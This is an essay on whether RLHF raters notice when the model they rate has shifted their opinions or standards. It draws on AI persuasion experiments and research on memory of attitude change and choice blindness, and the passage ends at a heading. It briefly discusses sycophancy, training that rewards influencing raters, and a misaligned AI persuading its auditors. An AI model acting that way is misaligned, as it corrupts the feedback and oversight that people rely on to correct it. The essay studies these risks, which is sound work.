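# Can human feedback raters tell when the model they are rating has changed their views?

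## How raters' judgements train a model, and what it means for their views to change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs, so that it learns to produce outputs people are likely to prefer. Companies that build chatbots use RLHF after first training the model to predict text, because this alone does not make a model helpful or safe. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, and they include paid annotators and ordinary users who click a thumbs-up.

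The method treats raters' judgements as measurements of a model's output, but reading a lot of that output can change what a rater thinks. When it does, the model influences the rater's later judgements, which are then used to train its next version. Developers could correct for this if raters noticed the change and reported it. Whether they would notice is an empirical question, but interpreting the evidence requires first understanding what a rater does, which views might change and what would count as noticing.

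### From a comparison to a trained model

A rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that developers use this format because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The rater may also mark how much better the chosen answer is, on an eight-point scale in some early work, but developers usually keep only which answer won. When several raters have judged the same answers, developers then combine their verdicts, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as a separate step in the pipeline.

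Next, developers fit a reward model to the choices. This is a second AI model, which gives any answer a score, and the scores have to predict which answer raters would pick. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. To fit the scores, the software starts with a record of raters' choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable.

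In the last stage, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers during training. Direct preference optimization, a popular simpler method, drops the separate reward model and trains the model directly on the raters' choices (*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, 2026). This method depends just as heavily on the raters.

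The score r depends on the prompt and the answer, with no term for the date or for how many of the model's earlier answers the rater has read. The formula therefore assumes that preferences do not depend on the model under evaluation. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies the textbook, lists drift during and after labelling as one reason the theory behind a single reward score does not fit RLHF. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that every rater has a stable view to begin with.

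Drift in raters' preferences changes what the reward model learns. For example, raters might at first choose A over B 27 times in 100, which corresponds to a score difference of −1, and after some weeks with the model choose A 73 times in 100. If the developer pools equal numbers of early and late comparisons, the choices split evenly and the fitted difference is zero. The reward model then scores the two answers as equal, although the raters weren't indifferent between them in either period. If the developer uses only the late comparisons, the reward model fits them well, but the developer can mistake the influenced preference for the original one.

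Developers also repeat this process during training. According to Lambert's chapter, comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so teams collect new comparisons as training goes on. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Raters in the later stages read text that earlier choices had already shaped, and wherever influencing a rater raises the score, training rewards influence as well as quality.

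### Who gives the feedback

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, according to Lambert. A typical smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks. A paid rater would therefore see the model's output for roughly six weeks at most under one contract, though the same person may come back for the next. The hours each rater works are harder to establish, and Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches, because quality is still poor, and hope for their gains in the later weeks. If the same raters stay on, the judgements used to train the model come disproportionately from people who have already been reading its output for some weeks.

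Users are the other human source of feedback. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. Some developers train on these clicks, while others use them only to compare models. Users may use a chatbot for years, on subjects they choose. They also judge replies to their own prompts, and Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

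AI judges now do some of the rating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, represents this by replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability that an AI judge does. AI feedback is much cheaper than human feedback and can match it on summarization and dialogue. But AI judges have biases of their own, and many systems keep some human supervision to anchor them. People also write the principles that some AI judges apply. Human views therefore enter the process at fewer points than before, and a change in views at one of those points may affect more labels.

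Some work is too hard for a rater to judge unaided. Few people, for example, can check a long proof or a large program by reading it. Scalable oversight methods help people judge such work, often by using other AI systems. One model may write a critique of another's answer, or two models may argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that a person can recognise a flaw once it has been pointed out. These methods are meant to change the rater's mind, which becomes a problem when the rater is swayed by the skill of an argument rather than its truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions the danger that an AI system with misaligned objectives could use persuasion on the people whose job is to audit it.

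### Opinions, standards and trust

A rater who compares answers to questions about the minimum wage might, after a month, come to agree with the model's usual position and prefer answers that take it. This change of opinion about the minimum wage affects only comparisons where the subject comes up.

A rater's standards for a good answer can also change, and this affects every comparison, whatever its subject. These standards have plenty of room to change, since "helpful", as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who has read hundreds of answers full of headings and long lists may come to think that a thorough answer looks like that. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data, but a record of choices cannot show whether raters had those tastes before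 they started or acquired them on the job. This kind of change is probably especially hard for raters to notice, because they would be judging answers by the changed standards.

Raters' trust in the model can also change, and it affects how much they check. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had about 3,200 American voters use a purpose-built chatbot for four weeks before their main experiment began. Mean trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The rise is modest, and because everyone used the chatbot, we can't tell how much of it the chatbot caused. Trust can also grow where it should not. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it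 or against it. Those who heard the model argue for the conspiracy reported greater trust in AI afterwards than those who heard it argue against.

### The induced shift

For any of these views, let Y(1) be the rater's view after exposure to a model, and Y(0) the view that the same rater would have held at the same moment without it. The induced shift is the difference:

induced shift = Y(1) − Y(0)

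The induced shift is the difference between a rater's view after reading the model's answers and the view they would have held without reading them. Only one of these can be observed, since a given rater either has read the answers or has not. Comparing the rater's views before and after doesn't isolate the induced shift, because other influences can change those views too. For example, a rater's support for a policy might rise from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale during a month of work, when the news alone would have raised it to 50. The visible change is 15 points, but the induced shift is 5. Another rater might stay at 60 throughout but would have dropped to 50 without the model, so the induced shift is 10 points even though there is no visible change.

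If people are randomly assigned to talk to the model or not, the difference between the two groups' mean views estimates the average shift the model induced. This works because the group that did not talk to the model shows, within sampling error, what the other group would have thought without it. But an average can hide individual shifts. If a model moved half its raters up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the mean shift would be zero.

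### How far conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments to estimate such an average for AI persuasion, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model, and then rated the statement again. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue for a fixed position, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points towards the model's position, and 15.2 points among people who initially opposed it. When the researchers surveyed some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. Conversation also moved people 41% to 52% more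 than a 200-word message by the same model, so raters who converse with a model are probably influenced more than raters who only read finished answers.

Studies from 2026 are smaller but use newer models, and the immediate effects have not shrunk. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, with 6,923 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average AI effect of 13.9 points in their first two studies, against 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Most of it wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the first, a conversation raised the share of participants who took the model's side by about 20 percentage points on college tuition for illegal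 immigrants, and by about 14 on the minimum wage. (These are shares of people, so they do not compare directly with points on an opinion scale.)

People's behaviour can change too. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuasion raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that its effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Clicking on the better answer is also a behaviour, so a researcher who tracks only raters' stated opinions could miss a change in what they click.

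Most of these experiments used models that were instructed to persuade, which a model under evaluation normally is not. But a model may change people's views without such instructions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, found that opinions shifted even when the model was not explicitly told to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes similar evidence for the summaries that chatbots write in reply to simple questions about history.

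The main experiment of Velez and colleagues is the strongest reason for caution about all these figures. For eight weeks, their chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation provided an opening. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the shift produced by one openly persuasive conversation (0.36). The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the targeted participants never saw it do so. This rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

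Unlike these users, a paid rater doesn't choose the subject and must read the answers to be paid. The same study included a side test closer to these conditions, in which the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and compared them with others whose chatbot gave a balanced account. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The participants were chatting rather than grading, so the figure is only a guide, but it suggests that a model with a steady slant could move raters on an assigned subject much more than the main result implies.

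### What a rater might fail to notice

A rater whose view has changed might be wrong about three separate things. The first is whether the view changed, and in which direction; knowing this is change awareness. The second is what changed it; knowing this is source awareness. The third is whether the change was warranted, meaning whether the model gave good reasons for it.

A rater can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. One rater may know that they have become more favourable to a higher minimum wage but attribute the change to the news. Another may suspect the model of trying to persuade them without realising that it succeeded. Velez and colleagues found slight suspicion of this kind in the covert experiment, where targeted participants rated the chatbot 0.128 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than the control group did. After an openly persuasive conversation,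 the difference was 1.55 standard deviations. These ratings don't measure whether participants knew that their own opinion had changed.

Whether a change was warranted is the hardest of the three for a rater to judge, and it may matter most for training. A rater with a mistaken belief ought to change it on reading an accurate answer, and a developer would want to keep the judgements that follow. But people seem to be poor at telling this case from one in which an inaccurate answer misleads them. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones. So a rater could correctly recognise that the model had changed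 their mind and still be wrong to think the change an improvement.

The obvious way to find out what raters notice is to ask them. A self-report is a rater's own answer to a question about whether, how much or why their view changed. Two numbers are needed to judge how good self-reports are. The hit rate is the share of raters with changed views who report a change. The false-alarm rate is the share of raters with unchanged views who report a change.

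Invented figures show why one number is not enough to judge a questionnaire. Suppose the views of 100 raters have shifted and those of another 100 have not. On a first questionnaire, 70 of the shifted raters report a change, a hit rate of 70%, but so do 65 of the unshifted raters. Only 52% of the 135 people who say yes have shifted, barely more than the 50% in the whole group. A second questionnaire has a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of the 32 people who say yes, 30 have shifted, so a yes is reliable enough to act on. A no is much less reliable, since 70 of the 168 people who say no have also shifted.

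Calculating either rate requires knowing whose views shifted, which depends on the missing Y(0), and deciding how large a shift counts as a change. An experiment with a control group partly solves the problem. If the control participants talked with a neutral model about something unrelated, any who say the conversation changed their view of the issue have raised a false alarm. Suppose 38% of them say this, compared with 40% of the people who talked with the persuasive model. The 40% is then almost no evidence of awareness, although it would look like a fair degree of awareness without the control group's figure.

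## Asking people whether their view has changed

To say whether their view has changed, raters have to compare it with the view they held before. Usually nobody wrote the earlier view down, so they have to rely on memory. Psychologists have tested this kind of memory since about 1970, generally by recording people's opinions, changing those opinions, and then asking them what they used to think.

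### Remembering an earlier opinion

Bem and McConnell (1970) tested self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Students who wrote an essay against their own position moved towards the position they had defended. They then remembered having held nearly the same attitude before writing the essay.

Goethals and Reckman (1973) produced the same error through conversation. They asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including bussing pupils to schools outside their neighbourhood to integrate schools racially. A couple of weeks later, students who agreed about bussing met in small groups with a confederate of the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite side. The students moved towards the confederate's position. According to the psychologist Jeremy Dean, in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, students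 who had opposed bussing then remembered having been much more favourable to it than they had been, and students who had favoured it remembered having opposed it. A control group that skipped the discussion recalled its earlier opinions correctly. Students in the discussion groups also denied that the discussion had significantly changed their views, and thought that it had, if anything, confirmed them.

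Those experiments concerned attitudes, which include how a person feels about something. Raters often judge matters of fact, so Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, are relevant because they looked for the same error in factual beliefs. At the start of a semester, American psychology students rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers invited only students with a clear position (1 to 3 or 7 to 9) to take part. They chose spanking partly because few of the students had children, so their views would probably be easier to change.

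In the first experiment, 128 students came to the laboratory 7 to 11 weeks later and read a text of about 1,900 words on the research into spanking. Half of them, chosen at random, read a text that supported their belief, and the rest read one that opposed it. After a five-minute break and some tests of their memory of the text, they rated their belief again. The experimenter then took away their answer sheet and gave them another, which asked them to circle the answer they had given at the start of the semester.

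The second experiment, with 117 students and a gap of 6 to 10 weeks, was closer to how students normally study. Students read a printed copy, which they could underline and take notes on, and afterwards listed as much evidence as they could for each side. The table gives mean ratings from both experiments. Wolfe and Williams reversed the scale for believers, so a low number always means a strong form of the student's original position.

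| Experiment and text | At the start | After reading | Recalled start | Actual change | Remembered change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 1.79 | 0.44 |
| 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 | 1.74 | 0.44 |
| 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 | 0.32 | −0.10 |

Students who read an opposing text moved by nearly 1.8 points but remembered moving by only 0.44, about a quarter of the distance. On average, they became less sure of their original view but stayed on the same side of 5, the midpoint of the scale. They also remembered having been less sure at the start than they were.

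Reading carefully didn't seem to help students remember their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams found no link between the accuracy of a student's recollection and how well they recognised sentences from the text, answered questions about it or listed its evidence. They could have missed a weak link with so few students, but their results don't suggest that a more attentive rater would be more aware of being influenced. The order of the questions doesn't explain the error either. In later work, the same researchers had some students recall their old belief before stating their current one, and this made no difference.

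Ross (1989) proposed that such errors arise because people usually reconstruct an old attitude instead of retrieving it. They start from their present attitude, which is easy to call to mind, and then apply an assumption about whether attitudes of this kind tend to change. Someone who assumes stability concludes that the old attitude was much like the present one. A student who circled 2 in September and would circle 5 today may therefore circle 4 or 5 when asked about September. Wolfe and Williams add a compatible explanation, that the newly read text is the freshest material in memory and influences what the student reconstructs.

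Ross's theory also allows for the opposite error, in which people who assume they have changed remember their old selves as more different than they were. Some research suggests that people exaggerate favourable changes in their own personality. A rater who believes the job has made them a better judge of answers might therefore report an improvement even if there was none.

### Forgetting, or not noticing

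The students in Wolfe and Williams's experiments had given their first rating up to 11 weeks earlier and may simply have forgotten it, so their poor recall doesn't necessarily mean they failed to notice their opinion change.

Comparing the two groups of readers removes part of the problem. In the first experiment, students who read an opposing text misremembered their starting point by 1.35 points, compared with 0.42 points for those who read a supporting text. Both groups had the same number of weeks to forget. Both had also started with extreme ratings, and people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. In their statistical analysis, the researchers traced essentially all of the opposing-text group's extra 0.93 points of error to how far the students' beliefs had moved. The corresponding difference in the second experiment was 0.88 points.

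But this subtraction doesn't rule out that forgetting alone caused the larger error in the opposing-text group. If everyone had completely forgotten their first rating and guessed it from their present belief, students whose belief had hardly moved would guess almost correctly, which would hide their forgetting, while students whose belief had moved would guess badly.

The same objection applies to the control group in the bussing experiment, whose opinions had not changed. Those students could have answered correctly by reporting what they thought that day, so their accuracy does not prove Dean's claim that forgetting had nothing to do with the result. The experiment's better evidence is that students who took part in the discussion denied it had changed their views. They had only just left it, and they were asked about its effect rather than about an answer from weeks before.

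Forgetting over weeks isn't a problem within a single session. A rater who typed in an opinion an hour ago may well remember the number. Most raters, however, never state an opinion at the start, so they have to reconstruct what they thought. They may not even have had a definite view. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some of their students formed a belief about spanking only when the questionnaire asked for one. The risk within a session is therefore that the rater doesn't notice the change as it happens. A rater on a six-week contract faces both this risk and ordinary forgetting, over about the same interval as the students.

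### "More or less likely"

A researcher might try to avoid the memory problem by asking people directly whether something changed their view. Opinion pollsters often do this. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) documents nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. Graham and Coppock call this the change format. Respondents are usually asked whether a piece of news makes them more or less likely to support a person or policy.

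Their leading example is a poll that JMC Analytics conducted during the 2017 Senate race in Alabama, after the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, was accused of sexual misconduct. The firm asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. Of these, 29% answered "more likely", 38% answered "less likely", and 33% said the allegations made no difference. Among evangelical Christians, more people answered "more likely" than "less likely". Some commentators concluded that the allegations had won Moore votes.

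Graham and Coppock think that many of these voters supported Moore anyway and chose "more likely" because it was the closest option the poll gave them for saying so. This is response substitution, which means answering a question about change by stating one's present opinion. A voter who does this may not be confused about their own mind, but their answer is misleading because they use it to report something the question didn't ask.

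If that explanation is right, people who have already been able to state their opinion should have less need to express it when asked whether their view has changed. Graham and Coppock tested this with nine pieces of news or information, asking a random subset of respondents for their current level of support just before the change question. The extra question lowered the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points overall. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* gives corrected reductions of 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents. The figure for independents is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the pattern makes sense because people without a party have less partisanship to express.

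One of the nine was a list of provisions in the 2017 tax reform. Among 37 Republicans asked only whether the list had changed their support, 70.3% reported becoming more supportive and none reported becoming less supportive. Among 47 who were asked the level question first, 29.8% reported becoming more supportive. The groups were small, but the drop is large, and in a randomised comparison the list had no detectable effect on Republicans' support.

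People's reports of how their views had changed were least accurate in the case of Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Few respondents outside his district would have heard of him, so the researchers could show the accusation to some people and withhold it from others. Among respondents who were asked how the accusation had changed their support without first being asked how much they supported him, 86.8% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 56.8% of Republicans reported no change. But in the randomised comparison, the accusation changed Democrats' support by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero, and lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points. Democrats had little support for Cornish to lose, and their reports of change apparently expressed that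 low support.

Psychologists had found something similar in research on polarisation. People who read arguments on both sides of a controversy often report that their view has become more extreme, but Wolfe and Williams note that ratings taken before and after reading tend not to show this change.

### Asking for two opinions

Graham and Coppock propose replacing the single question about change with a pair of questions about opinions, the counterfactual format. The respondent first states their present view, and then the view they think they would have held without the information. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first. The result matches the induced shift, Y(1) − Y(0), except that a guess stands in for Y(0):

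reported change = Y(1) − guessed Y(0)

The reported change can therefore be wrong only if the respondent misjudges Y(0), the answer they would have given without the information. For example, a respondent might answer 5 with the information when they would have answered 3 without it. If they guess that they would have answered 4, they report a change of 1 point when the true change is 2. Asking both questions also lets people express their present opinion in the first answer, so they have less reason to express it in the second.

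Graham and Coppock used this format in randomised experiments to measure how accurate the guesses are. One group read a short description that included a piece of information, such as the accusation against Cornish, while a control group read the same description without it. Both groups stated their opinion, and the difference between their averages gave an estimate of the true average change. Each person then guessed how they would have answered in the other group, and the researchers compared the guesses with the other group's actual answers.

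The researchers ran four surveys. The first, with 417 people, tested eight pieces of information, and the second, with 2,475, tested two more. The researchers analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, so these two surveys provide 20 comparisons with a randomised benchmark. The third, with 1,110 people, repeated parts of the second with yes-or-no answers, and the results were very similar. The fourth, with 1,074, tested only the effect of asking for people's present opinion first.

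The change format gave the wrong direction in 12 of the 20 comparisons and the counterfactual format in 3. The errata confirm both counts but correct a claim about the counterfactual format's 3 errors. In one of these, Democrats' answers about Cornish, people reported a drop of 0.49 points, clearly different from zero, although the accusation had no measurable effect. The change format did no better than chance, but its 12 errors don't show that people reliably report the opposite of the truth, because many of the true effects were close to zero, where the sign is partly luck.

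People who guess the direction of a change correctly can still misjudge its size. In six of the 20 comparisons, the guessed change differed from the true change by more than chance would explain, and in all six the guess was too small. The averages in that test combine people who had seen the information with people who had not. Raters are always in the position of those who have seen it, and that group's guesses look less accurate on their own. The figures below come from means listed in *Supplementary materials for Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020). The first four rows use seven-point scales and the last two use six-point scales. Discrepancies of 0.01 are due to rounding.

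| Information and respondents | Y(0), control group | Y(1), informed group | Informed group's guess of Y(0) | True change | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder rates with and without the death penalty, Democrats | 3.54 | 4.40 | 4.42 | +0.85 | −0.02 |
| Accusation against Cornish, Republicans | 5.32 | 3.31 | 4.48 | −2.01 | −1.17 |
| A candidate's endorsement of Trump, Republicans | 5.87 | 4.90 | 5.02 | −0.97 | −0.12 |
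| A candidate's support for charter schools, Republicans | 5.58 | 4.57 | 4.62 | −1.01 | −0.05 |
| Obama's order against torture, Democrats | 3.87 | 4.69 | 4.65 | +0.82 | +0.04 |
| Trump's order on coal ash, Democrats | 4.77 | 3.89 | 4.09 | −0.88 | −0.20 |

Apart from the Cornish case, people whose views had moved by an average of almost a full point reported practically no change. They had learned the information minutes earlier, in the same short survey, and didn't have to remember an answer from weeks ago. They still placed their alternative view too close to their present one, much as the students had placed their past beliefs. Forgetting over a long delay therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a rater at the end of a session could make the same mistake.

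These are the six worst cases out of 20, so chance has probably made the errors look bigger than is typical, and the groups in the first survey were small. People did better with a candidate who faced several misconduct allegations and had a long history of misconduct. Democrats' average guess was a drop of 1.35 points, and the true drop was 1.36. But that average combines Democrats who had read about the misconduct, who reported a drop of 0.77, with those who had not, who predicted a drop of 1.78 for themselves. With only about 100 people, the gap between 0.77 and 1.36 could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the gaps in the table.

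### Tests on public events

Researchers can withhold an accusation against an obscure legislator, but not news that everyone has already heard, so for famous events the counterfactual format has to rely on people imagining that they don't know. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats in June 2023, after federal prosecutors charged Donald Trump with mishandling classified documents, by randomly assigning one format to each of 5,011 Americans. In the change format, 43% of Republican primary voters said the indictment made them more likely to vote for Trump in the primary, and 16% said less likely. In the counterfactual format, such voters gave themselves a 64.1% chance of voting for him and guessed that it would have been 65.7% without the indictment, so by their own estimates the indictment lowered his support by 1.6 points.

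This survey also addressed the objection that the seven-point scale in the earlier ones may be too coarse to pick up small changes, so the counterfactual format might understate how many people changed their views. Barari and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100. Even when they counted a one-point difference as a change, far fewer partisans moved in the direction that suited their side in the counterfactual format than in the change format. Among people who planned to vote in neither party's primary, the two formats gave broadly similar results. Response substitution is again the more likely explanation, though without a control group the survey could not show whether the 1.6-point figure was accurate.

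A later panel study could check both formats against what people went on to do. The study regularly interviewed about 6,000 Americans, and one round was under way on 30 May 2024, when a New York jury convicted Trump on 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. People who answered that round before the verdict served as a control group for those who answered after it.

The two groups' support for Trump barely differed. Among people who had planned to vote for him a month earlier, those interviewed after the verdict were 1.5 percentage points more likely to still support him, which is within sampling error. Yet when asked in the change format, 60.5% of these supporters said the conviction made them much more likely to vote for him.

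The counterfactual format also gave wrong results, in the other direction. Before the verdict, the researchers had asked people how they would vote if the jury found Trump guilty and if it found him not guilty. About one in ten of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he was found not guilty. Taken at face value, these answers predicted a loss of 8 to 10 points, which never came. Support for Trump in this group was about 29 points lower than among his other supporters both before and after the verdict. They were lukewarm supporters throughout, and they seem to have expressed this when asked to imagine a conviction. So the format doesn't fully prevent response substitution.

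Respondents in the conviction study were predicting their reaction to something that had not happened, while a rater would be looking back on answers they had actually read. The study's two methods also measured slightly different things, because opinions from before the verdict already reflected some expectation of it, whereas the paired questions compared a certain conviction with a certain acquittal. To check whether this explained the discrepancy, the researchers looked only at supporters who had not expected a conviction, and found no effect among them either. The failure to identify individuals does carry over to raters. Even when people say their view would differ under a given condition, a researcher can't assume that they are the people whose view changed.

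### Two errors in opposite directions

Memory bias leads people whose views have changed to report that they have not, which lowers the hit rate of self-reports. Response substitution raises the false-alarm rate, because it leads people to report a change when their views have stayed the same. Together, these errors can cause a questionnaire to identify the wrong people as having changed their views.

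Suppose two raters, Anna and Ben, have spent a month rating a model's answers about the minimum wage. Anna's support for raising it has gone from 30 to 55 on a 100-point scale, but she feels she has always held her current view, so she reports no change. Ben's support has stayed at 85. When asked whether the answers made him more or less supportive, he picks "more supportive" to show that he favours an increase. A developer who discards the judgements of raters who report a change will lose Ben's, even though the model did not affect them, and keep Anna's.

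We also can't assume that the errors cancel out over many raters, and even if they do, the answers can be wrong about who changed. Suppose the model has shifted the views of 30 raters out of 100, all of whom deny it, while 30 of the others report a change that did not happen. The questionnaire would correctly show that 30% of raters had changed, but it would be wrong about all 60 of these people. The Cornish answers came close to this, with most reports of change coming from the party that had not moved.

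Which error is more common probably depends on how the question is worded and how firmly people hold the view. Asking people what they used to think can lead them to project their present view onto the past, and the students who did this did not hold firm views about spanking. Asking whether they have become more or less supportive lets committed people show their commitment, and partisans did this most. Raters' standards for a good answer are likely to resemble the students' views, since few raters will have put those standards into words before starting, let alone taken a side on them. If so, missed changes would be the greater concern with raters, though no experiment described here tested this.

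### A question for a rater

For a rater who has spent four weeks on the minimum wage, a question in the counterfactual format might read:

> 1. How strongly do you support or oppose raising the minimum wage, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support)?
>
> 2. Suppose you had spent the past four weeks rating answers on other subjects and had not read any of this model's answers about the minimum wage. How would you have answered question 1?

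Raters state their present opinion first, so that it is settled before the next question. The scale is fine enough to register a small shift. Question 2 describes a specific alternative, the same work on other subjects, because "without the model" could mean anything from a different model to a month off. The wording does not hint that the answers were slanted, since Graham and Coppock warn that a reminder can itself push people towards a response.

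If a rater answers 60 and then 40, they believe that the model's answers made them 20 points more supportive. A developer could reasonably follow this up, particularly if many raters on the same subject report shifts in the same direction. But Graham and Coppock stress that such a figure is a belief about an effect. Developers would need a benchmark from raters who never saw the answers before they could treat the 20 points as an estimate of how far the answers moved the rater.

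An answer of 60 and 60 is much less informative. A rater whom the model has not influenced would give it, but so could one like the Democrats who read about the torture order, whose support rose by 0.82 points but who reported a rise of 0.04. Question 2 also names the model's answers as the possible cause, so a rater who knows that their support has risen but attributes the rise to the news would answer 60 and 60 too. That rater has change awareness without source awareness, and the two questions can't distinguish them from someone who has noticed nothing. Asking separately what raters thought four weeks ago would help in principle, but it brings back the memory problem.

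Adapting the format to a rater's standards is harder. The developer could show two answers, ask which is better, and then ask which the rater would have preferred before starting the job. The second question requires the rater to imagine judging by standards they no longer use and may never have been aware of. The developer also can't tell from the replies whether a change was warranted, since a rater who learned something true and a rater whom the model misled could both answer 60 and 40.

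If a developer added a third question asking what in the answers changed the rater's mind, the replies would be hard to trust, because people can give sincere reasons for a choice they never made.

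## Annotators who defended a choice they had not made

Asking raters what changed their minds assumes that people can observe the causes of their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that they mostly cannot. In their best-known demonstration, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by to examine four identical pairs of nylon stockings and say which was the best quality and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

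According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a judgement by considering what would plausibly lead someone to it, not by looking back at how they reached it. A finer knit is a plausible reason to prefer one pair of stockings over another, but the pair's position on the table is not. These explanations are right only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea by giving women a long file on a job applicant and varying five details, such as whether the applicant had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, then said how each detail had influenced them. People who had not read the file guessed how details of this kind would influence such judgements. For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true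 effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. The outsiders did about as badly, so having made the judgements gave the readers no advantage in explaining them.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a person's correct report of what influenced them should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A developer could apply the same test to raters. People who have never rated the model would read a description of its answers and guess which features would change a rater's mind. If the raters' explanations were no more accurate than these guesses, the developer would learn nothing by asking raters.

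Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be especially unaware of what they called the mechanics of judgement, such as the order in which things appear and the contrast between them. A rater who compares two answers side by side is exposed to both.

### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people would notice if they were handed an option they had not chosen. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when every later sign of suspicion was counted.

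Johansson and colleagues used the term "choice blindness" for people's failure to notice that an option presented as their choice is the one they rejected. Some participants justified the swapped choice by citing features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Coders who did not know which choices had been swapped found the explanations of swapped and real choices equally confident, detailed and emotional.

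Few people have much at stake in a choice between strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used moral opinions instead. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. For example, a participant who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should.

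When the participants read their answers aloud and explained them, they caught 41% of the reversals on the spot, or 47% including those they later claimed to have noticed. Over half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme ratings caught more reversals but still missed almost a third. Those who described their moral convictions as strong in general did no better, so how firm raters believe their views are may be a poor predictor of what they would notice.

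### Fifty annotators and 200 swaps

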